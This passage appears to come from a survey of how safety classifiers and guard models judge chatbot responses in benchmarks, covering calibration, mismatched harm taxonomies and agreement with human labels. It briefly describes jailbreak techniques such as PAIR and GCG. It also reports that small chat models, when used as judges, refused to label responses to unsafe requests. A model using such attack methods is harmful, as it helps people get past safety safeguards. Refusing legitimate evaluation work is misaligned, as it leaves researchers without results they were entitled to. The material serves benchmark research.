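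Both measures also depend on how many continuations the model writes, since more continuations give more chances of a high score. PolygloToxicityPrompts uses 10 and RealToxicityPrompts uses 25, so we can't compare their values directly, even for the same model.

All five language models in the original study, including one trained only on Wikipedia, had a toxicity probability near or above 0.5 even for prompts that were not themselves toxic. The very short continuations may partly explain this. Welbl and colleagues point out that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that stopping at a fixed length can cut "assistant" to "ass", which may set off the classifier. When they allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, their own model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.37. The comparison between models changed little, and agreement between Perspective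 and human raters tended to improve with length.

### High scores after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, also tested whether lower scores on RealToxicityPrompts meant less toxic text. They started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and tried three ways of making it less toxic:

- They removed documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 from the training data. The strictest of these filters kept only 22% of the documents.
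- They had the model write up to four continuations and stop at the first one that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, they kept the lowest-scoring one.
- They used a method called PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal representations as it writes to steer it away from toxic text.

With all three methods together and the strictest data filter, the toxicity probability fell from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts, and from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic ones.

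The team then collected human ratings for 300 continuations from each version of the model. At least three annotators rated each continuation, using labels adapted from Perspective's annotation instructions. High scores had become rare, so the team included extra high-scoring continuations and corrected for this when calculating averages.

Versions with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings too, so on average people agreed that the methods worked. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as detoxification became stronger. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations with such high scores were false positives.

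This roughly matches the table of probabilities above. As toxic continuations become rarer, mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining high scores. The mistakes also had a pattern. Among continuations scoring above 0.5, 4.1% of those from the original model contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

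The evidence for the most extreme case is thin, because only three continuations in the sample fell into the top score band when the team combined all three methods. The annotators also disagreed fairly often, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to Cohen's kappa) of 0.48 across all models. But false positives increased across several versions of the model, not just the one with three examples.

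A score can also mislead about who is affected. Welbl and colleagues gave the models tweets in African-American English and in the English more typical of white Americans. After the strictest data filtering, the toxicity probability was 0.22 for the first group of tweets and 0.14 for the second. Human raters found no such gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average rating was 0.02 for continuations of the African-American English tweets and 0.04 for the others, a difference well within the margin of error for samples of 100.

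Welbl and colleagues argue that once scores are very low, it is unclear whether reducing them further makes the text less toxic. A developer could put a lot of effort into teaching a model to avoid the word "gay" and see its benchmark score improve.

### Calibration of guard models

Researchers need a guard model's probabilities to be accurate if they want to move its threshold away from 0.5 or have people review only the uncertain cases.

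The usual measure of this is expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses the model's confidence in whichever label it chose, so a response with a 3% probability of being unsafe counts as a "safe" verdict with 97% confidence. The researcher sorts the N verdicts into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are correct:

ECE = sum over bins of (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

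Here n is the number of verdicts in the bin. Suppose a guard model makes 80 verdicts in one bin, with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 85%, and 20 in another, with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.116, or 11.6%. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero.

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models across 12 public datasets of requests and responses. They left out Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint because the scores from such services can't simply be read as probabilities. On four datasets of responses, the average ECE ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for HarmBench's Llama 2 classifier. Liu and colleagues note that an ECE above 10% is usually considered poor. The first three versions of Llama Guard averaged 22.7%, 23.2% and 24.0%, so newer versions did not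 improve on this measure.

Several of the models, including Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, were overconfident. Most of their verdicts had a confidence of over 90%, including many that were wrong. If only uncertain cases went to human reviewers, the reviewers would never see these confident mistakes. The models' high confidence also means that moving the threshold from 0.5 to, say, 0.8 would change relatively few verdicts.

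Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. On a set of jailbreak attempts from HarmBench, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% for responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% for those from Solar. Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models trained on responses from a single source generalise poorly, and Llama Guard's training responses all came from Meta's models. If that is right, the same threshold could be strict for one chatbot and lenient for another in the same benchmark. But these groups contained only 69 and 45 responses, which Liu and colleagues divided into 15 bins, and ECE tends to be too high when bins contain so few examples.

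A guard model with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still be a poor judge. Llama Guard was best calibrated on the Llama 2 responses, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was lowest there, at 44.4%.

Liu and colleagues tried three repairs that don't require retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw numbers for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

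probability of unsafe = exp(z_unsafe/T) / (exp(z_safe/T) + exp(z_unsafe/T))

If the raw numbers are 0 for "safe" and 3 for "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is 95%. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers it to 82%. Scaling never changes which label is more likely, so it can't change a benchmark result that uses a threshold of 0.5. It makes a difference only at other thresholds or when researchers use the probabilities directly.

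Contextual calibration gives the model an input with no content, such as a space, and treats any preference for one label as a bias. It then divides the probability of each label by the probability that label received for the blank input. Batch calibration does something similar with the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled examples. Both can change verdicts. The average ECE on the four response datasets, in per cent, was as follows:

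| Guard model | No repair | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| Llama Guard | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
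| Aegis Guard Defensive | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| HarmBench (Llama 2) | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine models, but by a few points at most, and none of the methods brought any model's average below 10%. Contextual calibration often made results worse. When both the request and the response were blank, Llama Guard 3 sensibly gave "safe" a probability of 98.8%. Contextual calibration treats this as a bias and divides the probability of "unsafe" by 0.012. After the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, a response with a 2% probability of being unsafe ends up at about 63%. The method worked better for classifying requests, where it lowered the average ECE of five of the six models tested.

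Batch calibration works poorly when the data are heavily imbalanced. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful requests, so a good guard model should classify nearly all of them as unsafe. Batch calibration treats this as bias, and on those requests it raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.4% to 25.2%.

Temperature scaling needs labelled examples to choose a good value of T. Liu and colleagues mostly used XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests, and applied the same value to every other dataset. When they fitted T on 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix, the dataset that accompanies WildGuard, the new value reduced the error on that dataset's test set more than the XSTest value did.

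## When the classifier's harm categories differ from the benchmark's

A judge with accurate scores and a sensible threshold will still miss harmful responses if its policy doesn't cover them. Benchmark designers and the makers of moderation tools draw up their lists of harms separately, and no standard list exists. Mazeika and colleagues based the seven HarmBench categories on the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and on research into the misuse of language models. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built the categories for *SORRY-Bench*, which tests how often models refuse unsafe requests, from the lists in ten earlier benchmarks. They split vague categories such as "illegal activities" into narrower ones, used GPT-4 to sort the older requests into the new list, and revised the list until nothing important was left over. The final list has 44 categories, and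 they wrote or collected ten requests for each.

### What each tool covers

The table compares these two taxonomies with the categories of Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard 4, the newest version of Meta's model. "Full" means the tool's definitions include the harm, and "partial" means they include some of it. A tool with either mark may still not detect the harm reliably.

| Harm | In HarmBench | In SORRY-Bench | Perspective | OpenAI's endpoint | Llama Guard 4 |
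|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and hate speech | Harassment and bullying; hate speech | Harassment; a group of hate speech categories | Full (insult, threat, identity attack) | Full (harassment, hate) | Partial (hate) |
| Fraud | Fraud and scams | Fraud | None | Full (illicit) | Full (non-violent crimes) |
| Malware | Hacking and malware | System intrusion | None | Partial (illicit) | Full (non-violent crimes) |
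| Dangerous chemistry | Chemical and biological weapons; illegal drugs | Drug-related and weapon-related crimes | None | Full (illicit, illicit/violent) | Full (indiscriminate weapons, non-violent crimes) |
| Copyright | Copyrighted books and lyrics | Intellectual property crimes | None | None for HarmBench, partial for SORRY-Bench | Full (intellectual property) |
| Specialised advice | No category | Five categories, including legal advice | None | None | Partial (specialised advice) |

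Some of these marks are debatable. OpenAI's "illicit" category is for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, so it clearly covers a guide to writing a virus, but it may not cover a response containing only working code. It could also cover tips on selling pirated films, an intellectual property crime, but not a response that reproduces a chapter of a copyrighted novel. Llama Guard 4 has one category for financial, medical and legal advice, whereas SORRY-Bench has five advice categories.

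The table's entries would be different for older versions of the classifiers. For a benchmark paper from early 2024, before OpenAI added the "illicit" categories, OpenAI's column would have had "none" in every row except the first, apart from any overlap with its violence category.

### Missing categories

Inan and colleagues measured how Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint performed in 2023 on harms outside their categories. They used Llama Guard's test set and calculated a separate AUPRC for each of its six categories. For the two services, they compared the harmful responses in each category only with safe responses. They acknowledge that this made the task easier for the services than for Llama Guard, which also had to tell each category apart from the other five.

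The results for model responses are below. The chance level is roughly what the two services would get by assigning scores at random, given how common each category is in the data.

| Category | Chance level | Perspective | OpenAI's endpoint | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.23 | 0.558 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| Criminal planning | 0.40 | 0.501 | 0.625 | 0.933 |
| Sexual content | 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.258 | 0.787 |
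| Suicide and self-harm | 0.01 | 0.093 | 0.666 | 0.943 |
| Controlled substances | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.067 | 0.922 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.03 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.716 |

Neither OpenAI's endpoint nor Perspective had a category for controlled substances or weapons. Both did about as well as random scoring on controlled substances and only slightly better on weapons. The effect of lacking a category was clearest on self-harm, where OpenAI's endpoint had a category and scored 0.666, while Perspective had none and scored 0.093.

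Llama Guard's scores are less informative. Meta wrote the taxonomy, labelled the test set and trained the model on data from the same source, so Llama Guard should do well on this test set. OpenAI's scores for weapons and drugs are probably out of date, since its moderation endpoint now has categories that cover both.

### The limit on recall

A missing category limits the recall that a judge can achieve on a benchmark. Suppose a model gives 200 harmful responses, of which 120 fall in categories that the classifier covers and 80 do not. The classifier catches 90% of the first group. It also catches 10% of the second, perhaps because a few of those responses happen to contain threats or slurs. That makes 108 + 8 = 116 responses, a recall of 58%. In general, if s is the share of harmful responses in covered categories,

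recall = s × (recall inside the categories) + (1 − s) × (recall outside them)

Better training on the classifier's own policy can improve recall only on the harms that policy covers. If the classifier caught all 120 of the benchmark's harmful responses that its policy covers, along with 8 of the 80 that it doesn't, its recall on the benchmark would still be only 128 of 200, or 64%.

The share of harmful responses that the classifier's categories cover, s, can be very different from the share of requests they cover, because models refuse some kinds of request much more than others. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models and found that, on average, they complied with only about 10% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but most of them readily gave legal advice. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 requests for harassing messages and 100 for legal advice, and a model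 complies with 10 of the harassment requests and 80 of the legal ones. Perspective's categories cover half the requests, but only 10 of the 90 responses that the benchmark counts as harmful.

The mix of requests also varies between benchmarks described as covering the same subjects. In the ten older datasets that Xie and colleagues examined, requests about self-harm were about a third as common as requests about fraud. A classifier that covers self-harm but not fraud would therefore have a lower maximum possible score on those datasets than on SORRY-Bench, which has ten requests for each subject.

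### The same name with a different boundary

Two policies can both have a "self-harm" category but include different responses in it. Under the original Llama Guard policy, if a user expresses an intention to self-harm, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is a violation. HarmBench's corresponding categories cover encouraging self-harm and assisting suicide. An entirely supportive reply without such a link would violate the Llama Guard policy, but it would be hard to call it harmful under HarmBench's categories.

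The categories also differ on sexual content. SORRY-Bench has one category for advice on adult topics and another for generating explicit material. GPT-4o complied with most requests in the first and refused every request in the second. Xie and colleagues connect this to OpenAI's published rules of May 2024, which allow a model to discuss adult topics but not to write erotica on request. OpenAI's moderation endpoint exempts sex education from its sexual category, so it may label much of the advice on adult topics safe, while SORRY-Bench would count that advice as a failure to refuse.

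The law doesn't settle these boundaries either, because a category for illegal content covers different material in different countries. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States.

When a classifier and a benchmark use the same category name but apply different rules, the mismatch is harder to notice than a missing category. Llama Guard's strict rule on self-harm replies would create false positives on HarmBench, while OpenAI's exemption for sex education would create false negatives on SORRY-Bench. Inan and colleagues point out that two policies could set different thresholds for harm even if their taxonomies were perfectly aligned.

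To find such differences, a researcher has to read both sets of definitions and then score some borderline responses. A dozen supportive replies to users in distress would be enough to reveal the self-harm problem.

### Offensive wording and harmful help

Perspective and a jailbreak benchmark are also designed to measure different things. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition concerns a text's effect on other people in a conversation. In SORRY-Bench, a response counts as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request, even if it begins with a refusal or is full of ethical warnings. Without such help, it counts as a refusal, even when it begins "Sure, here is my response."

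A polite guide to fraud would count as harmful in SORRY-Bench but get a low score from Perspective. Conversely, if a user asks for a phishing email and the model replies only with insults, Perspective should flag the response, but SORRY-Bench counts it as a refusal.

Perspective's public definition describes a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this definition is questionable even for its original purpose. They cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations drew more replies and longer reply chains. Toxic comments may therefore attract some readers while driving others away. Jigsaw's instructions to annotators also differed from the public definition, because they allowed annotators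 to label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

Hartmann and colleagues found that some papers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without saying that these are different things. Incivility is the closest of the three to Perspective's original purpose, so we might expect it to work reasonably well there. Hartmann and colleagues report a test by Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), who compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgements of incivility. Trying every threshold, they got a maximum F1 score of 0.33. The formula for F1 is:

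F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With an F1 of 0.33, a classifier makes about four mistakes, counting both missed tweets and false alarms, for every uncivil tweet it correctly flags. Some of this may be because uncivil tweets are rare, which tends to lower F1. But no threshold could have made Perspective a good measure of incivility on those tweets.

An earlier study, *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), shows what Perspective misses. It used February 2019 transcripts of *PBS NewsHour*, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC and *Hannity* on Fox News. One reader picked out notably civil and uncivil passages. Two other people then rated 219 snippets of about 200 words each on four scales, one of which ran from polite to rude, without knowing why each snippet had been selected.

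The raters found Fox the least civil and PBS the most civil, with MSNBC in between. Perspective also rated Fox the least civil, but it rated PBS as less civil than MSNBC. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 for snippets and 0.29 for whole transcripts. Perspective did best on Fox, where the incivility was largely name-calling, as it often is in online comments. It gave low scores to sarcasm on MSNBC. People rated one sarcastic passage about whether the president would declare a national emergency 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, while Perspective gave it 0.12.

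Truncation may explain part of the gap. If Perspective was already scoring only the first 501 characters, it would have scored less than half of a typical 200-word snippet. But the cut-off would not explain why it did well on Fox and badly on MSNBC. Perspective also missed hostility that speakers expressed indirectly. Instructions for committing a crime are usually much politer than cable news, so it may miss those too.

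### Rules from particular industries

General taxonomies are a poor guide to specialised rules, such as those for lawyers or banks. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 moderation classifiers against such rules. They collected more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. The documents included platform rules, state bar associations' guidance and the EU's AI Act. They extracted over 1,000 rules with the help of language models and grouped these rules into more than 400 risk categories.

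Weakly safeguarded language models then wrote texts that broke each rule. A model was asked to turn each text into a matching safe one by changing as few words as possible while reversing the intent. A post that sells forged bank statements might become one that warns readers about them. The dataset has over 100,000 texts, about half of them safe. Because each pair shares a subject and much of its vocabulary, a classifier that relies on alarming words should do badly.

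The table gives recall, in per cent, for nine of the classifiers. Granite Guardian is a guard model from IBM.

| Classifier | Messaging platforms | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint, older text-only model | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's endpoint, 2024 model | 14.7 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 46.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
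| Llama Guard | 22.9 | 13.5 | 6.4 | 19.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 36.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.4 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 7.5 | 69.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 50.3 | 86.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 | 90.0 |

OpenAI's older model caught almost nothing outside social media. Its replacement caught nearly half the violations in cybersecurity, as we would expect after OpenAI added the "illicit" categories, although the new model is also generally more capable. It still caught hardly any violations in code, a domain that includes insecure programming and biased software as well as deliberate attacks.

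Recall alone makes some of these models look better than they are. On social media, the 19 classifiers averaged 0.701 precision and 0.479 recall, so about 30% of the flags were false alarms and more than half of the violations went unflagged. Kang and colleagues describe this as a conservative bias, a tendency to miss harm rather than raise false alarms.

In law, some models had the opposite problem. On a dataset that is half safe and half unsafe, a classifier that flags texts at random has a precision of 50%. If it flags a share r of all texts, its recall is also r and its F1 is r/(r + 0.5). Comparing this with the published F1 scores shows whether a high recall comes from recognising violations or just from flagging a lot:

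| Classifier | Recall in law (%) | F1 in law (%) | F1 from random flagging with the same recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 86.6 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.2 | 44.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.8 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| WildGuard | 63.8 | 76.4 | 56.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 74.3 | 80.2 | 59.8 |

The three Llama Guard models did no better than random flagging in law. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the violations, apparently because it flagged most texts, including safe ones. WildGuard and Granite Guardian did distinguish violations from safe texts. The comparison is approximate because the published scores may be averages over several groups of texts.

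The same calculation casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Kang and colleagues found that the smallest Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version (0.485 against 0.423), and took this as evidence that smaller guard models are not always worse. But the small model's F1 was within about 0.01 of random flagging in every domain. It beat the larger model because flagging half of all texts at random gives an F1 of 0.5, while a classifier that rarely flags text and catches few violations scores much lower.

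Newer versions of Llama Guard covered more harm categories, though not consistently. On rules from Instagram, the average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. For misinformation it rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but for hate speech it fell slightly between the third and fourth versions, from 0.777 to 0.734. On rules derived from the EU's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of violations, while Llama Guard 4 caught only 3.4%. A team that switched from version 2 to version 4 between two rounds of a privacy benchmark could therefore record far fewer violations even if the tested model had not changed.

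Poly-Guard tests judges of model responses only indirectly, because its texts were written by language models and many are posts, questions or instructions rather than a chatbot's replies. Kang and colleagues compared 14 classifiers in each of two domains, and 12 had a higher F1 on conversations in the code domain and 13 in cybersecurity, with an average improvement of more than 5%. So the recall figures may be somewhat low for benchmarks that show the judge a full exchange. But the differences between subjects are too large for the format of the texts to explain. On Instagram's rules, for instance, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

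### Putting the benchmark's policy in the prompt

A researcher using a guard model can try to fix the mismatch by replacing the categories in the model's prompt with the benchmark's. Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint don't allow this because their categories are fixed.

Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own taxonomy. They ran it first with its normal policy, then with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions (a zero-shot prompt, meaning one without examples), and finally with two to four examples added per category (a few-shot prompt). The examples included safe texts that were easy to mistake for unsafe ones.

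| Method | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own policy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.856 |

Changing the categories helped a little, and adding examples helped more. With both, Llama Guard outperformed OpenAI's endpoint on OpenAI's own data. But the total gain was only 0.035, from an already high starting score. The two taxonomies overlap a great deal, so Llama Guard could recognise most of the harmful texts under its own policy, and a new policy could improve the score only slightly. The experiment also tested users' prompts instead of model responses.

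Llama Guard was less accurate at identifying which of OpenAI's categories a text belonged to than at detecting harmful text overall. Its own policy puts hate, threatening hate and violence in a single category, and it has no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors. Giving the model examples reduced these errors too. Confusing one harm category with another affects a benchmark's results only if they are reported by category.

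It is less clear how well Llama Guard follows a policy quite unlike its own. Meta edited the category list during training, which taught the model to recognize whether one of its six categories was on the list. Applying a definition it has never seen, such as a benchmark's rule against insider trading, is a different skill, and the experiment on OpenAI's data mostly didn't test it.

To test whether a classifier follows the policy it is given, a researcher can score responses that help with fraud under the benchmark's full policy, then delete the fraud category and score them again. If nothing else in the policy covers fraud, the verdicts should change to "safe". If most remain "unsafe", the classifier is relying on what it learned in training instead of the policy. Llama Guard often labelled blank responses unsafe when they followed a harmful request, which shows that its verdicts can depend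 on more than the written rules.

General chat models also accept a written rule, and Xie and colleagues tested how much examples and fine-tuning helped them apply SORRY-Bench's. People labelled 7,040 responses as compliance or refusal. The team used 2,640 of the labels as examples or training data and the remaining 4,400 as a test. Cohen's kappa with the human labels was as follows:

| Judge | Rule only | Rule and examples | Fine-tuned |
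|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.796 | Not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.715 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.534 | 0.607 | 0.838 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.539 | 0.136 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.390 | 0.006 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.544 | −0.545 | 0.812 |

Examples helped the larger models slightly and made the three small ones much worse. Xie and colleagues attribute the abnormally low scores to the models' safety training. The models refused to give a verdict because the request they were judging was unsafe, and these refusals counted as disagreement. A guard model is less likely to fail this way because its developers trained it to output a label. Fine-tuning raised every tested model's score above 0.8, including those that had failed with examples.

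Fine-tuning also worked for Llama Guard. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on all of it. If a benchmark's policy is unusual and its designers can collect a few thousand labels, training a judge on them looks more reliable than rewriting a prompt, though it removes much of the convenience that made moderation tools attractive.

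Rewriting the policy also makes results harder to compare between papers, as it does with instructed chat models. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes a guard model's policy defines harm, and that researchers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

### Scoring only the shared categories

The other option is to keep the classifier's policy and drop the parts of the benchmark that the policy doesn't cover. This tests the classifier more fairly and also works with closed services. OpenAI did something similar when it evaluated its original classifier, matching other datasets' categories to its own where it could. Inan and colleagues object that some categories have no counterpart and that others match so loosely that the result depends on the researcher's judgement.

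Limiting a benchmark to the harms a classifier covers may leave very little of it. HarmBench's seven categories contain 22 types of behaviour. Perspective's attributes clearly cover two of these types, harassment and hate speech, and partly cover a third, graphic and age-restricted content. A version of HarmBench limited to these types would leave out hacking, chemical weapons, fraud, theft, election interference and most of what people usually mean by language model misuse.

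Scoring only the remaining categories can also make a model look safer than it is, because models tend to refuse requests for harassment. The model in the earlier example complied with 10 of 100 requests for harassing messages and 80 of 100 for legal advice. Its compliance rate is 45% on the full benchmark but 10% on the harassment requests alone. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports only the 10% as the model's "harmful response rate" would mislead its readers.

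Whether the 45% is the better figure depends on whether legal advice is harmful at all. Xie and colleagues expect people to disagree about this, and they designed their narrow categories so that users could leave out the ones they consider acceptable. A researcher who drops legal advice for that reason is making a policy decision and can defend it, but one who drops it because the classifier has no such category is letting the choice of classifier determine what the benchmark measures.

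A researcher could use a moderation classifier to score the categories it covers, have people or an instructed language model score the rest, and report the results for each category separately. Restricting the categories doesn't resolve differences in how the classifier and the benchmark define them, and it doesn't help when the judge measures rudeness but the benchmark is about harmful help. For example, Perspective covers harassment, but it may well give a low score to a courteous and detailed answer that tells a user how to find out where an ex-partner lives.

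## How well the verdicts match human labels

To find out how often a judge is right, researchers have people label a sample of responses and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. Most papers that report attack success rates omit this step. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing language models for weaknesses by attacking them, and only 13 used human annotation. But several teams have each run a range of judges on a single set of labelled responses. In these tests, agreement with the human labels varies widely between moderation tools, and also for the same tool from one test to the next.

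### Six judges on 300 responses

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) needed a judge for a public leaderboard of jailbreak attacks and defences. They collected 200 attempts to jailbreak models with harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520, along with the models' responses. Of these attempts, 100 used PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. Another 50 used GCG, which appends machine-optimised characters to the request, and the last 50 combined a prompt template with a random search for such characters. Three experts labelled every attempt, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The team also added 100 harmless examples from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

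The published error rates fit a split of 110 harmful and 190 safe responses, which is enough to work out Cohen's kappa for each judge (the last column):

| Judge | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 0.33 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 0.56 |
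| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 0.81 |

A judge that never flagged anything would have matched the human labels on 63% of these responses, so Llama Guard's 72% is poor. It missed 67 of the 110 harmful responses, whereas in the small experiment by Ran and colleagues it missed only two of 31. The two tests used different attacks and target models. Chao and colleagues also rewrote the prompt, adding a seventh category, for misinformation, and an instruction to label a response safe if it agrees to help but contains no harmful content. That instruction may have made Llama Guard flag fewer responses, but Llama Guard 2 had the same prompt and missed only 12.

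Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B, an open chat model from Meta, as the leaderboard's judge. GPT-4 did about as well, but it was expensive and OpenAI could change it at any time, while anyone can keep a copy of Llama 3. The researchers also wanted a low false positive rate, so that the leaderboard would not count harmless responses as jailbreaks, even if this made every attack look somewhat weaker. But Llama 3's rate was slightly higher than GPT-4's, and across the whole sample it flagged 126 responses as harmful, compared with 110 flagged by people.

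### When people label compliance

SORRY-Bench measures whether models comply with unsafe requests. Xie and colleagues tested existing tools on the same 4,400 labelled responses they used to test instructed and fine-tuned models. Six of the researchers labelled the responses, one person per response. Half the responses were to the benchmark's plain requests, and half were to versions rewritten in slang, code or other languages, or with persuasive arguments. Responses to the rewritten requests are harder to judge because a model may answer a coded request with nonsense, repeat a translated request without answering it, or respond to persuasion with a list that looks like help but is useless. The labelling rule counts all of these as refusals.

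| Judge | Kappa | Compliant responses flagged | Refusals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (threshold 0.5) | 0.01 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| MD-Judge | 0.37 | 55.0% | 18.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.37 | 65.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.41 | 53.7% | 14.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 | 48.5% | 2.8% |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 97.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 79.6% | 3.5% |

Perspective flagged almost nothing, because a response can comply with a harmful request without being toxic. Wan and colleagues found the same with another toxicity classifier, ToxiGuardrail. It flagged three of their 1,040 responses and none of the 48 that their annotator considered successful attacks, and they dropped it from their comparison.

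On SORRY-Bench, Llama Guard 2 matched human labels only slightly better than a search for refusal phrases did, although its kappa on JailbreakBench was 0.74. Some of the drop probably comes from mismatched policies, because SORRY-Bench has four times as many categories as Llama Guard 2. Unlike Llama Guard 2, WildGuard caught nearly every compliant response, but it also flagged a quarter of the refusals. If about 30% of the test responses were compliant, as in the full set of human labels, nearly four in ten of WildGuard's flags would be wrong.

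Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a much older language model with 110 million parameters, on their own labels. It reached a kappa of 0.75, which none of these ready-made classifiers matched. The comparison favours BERT, which had seen labelled answers to every request in the test. But a far smaller model could learn the labelling rule, which suggests that the guard models did badly because they had learned a different one.

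### OpenAI's endpoint before and after its upgrade

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know how useful a response would be to an attacker. They applied 17 jailbreak methods to 60 forbidden requests and collected 1,361 responses from four models. Three of the models rarely gave harmful answers, so the team included Dolphin, an open model whose developers had trained it not to refuse. Five hired labellers rated each response from 1 to 5. The team rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and used the median.

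With graded labels, a judge can be wrong by a little or a lot, so Souly and colleagues used two averages over all responses:

bias = average of (judge's score − human score)

mean absolute error = average of |judge's score − human score|

They also ranked the jailbreak methods by how well each worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, once by the human scores and once by each judge's, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table gives the results for seven of the nine judges:

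| Judge | Bias | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute error where people scored above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
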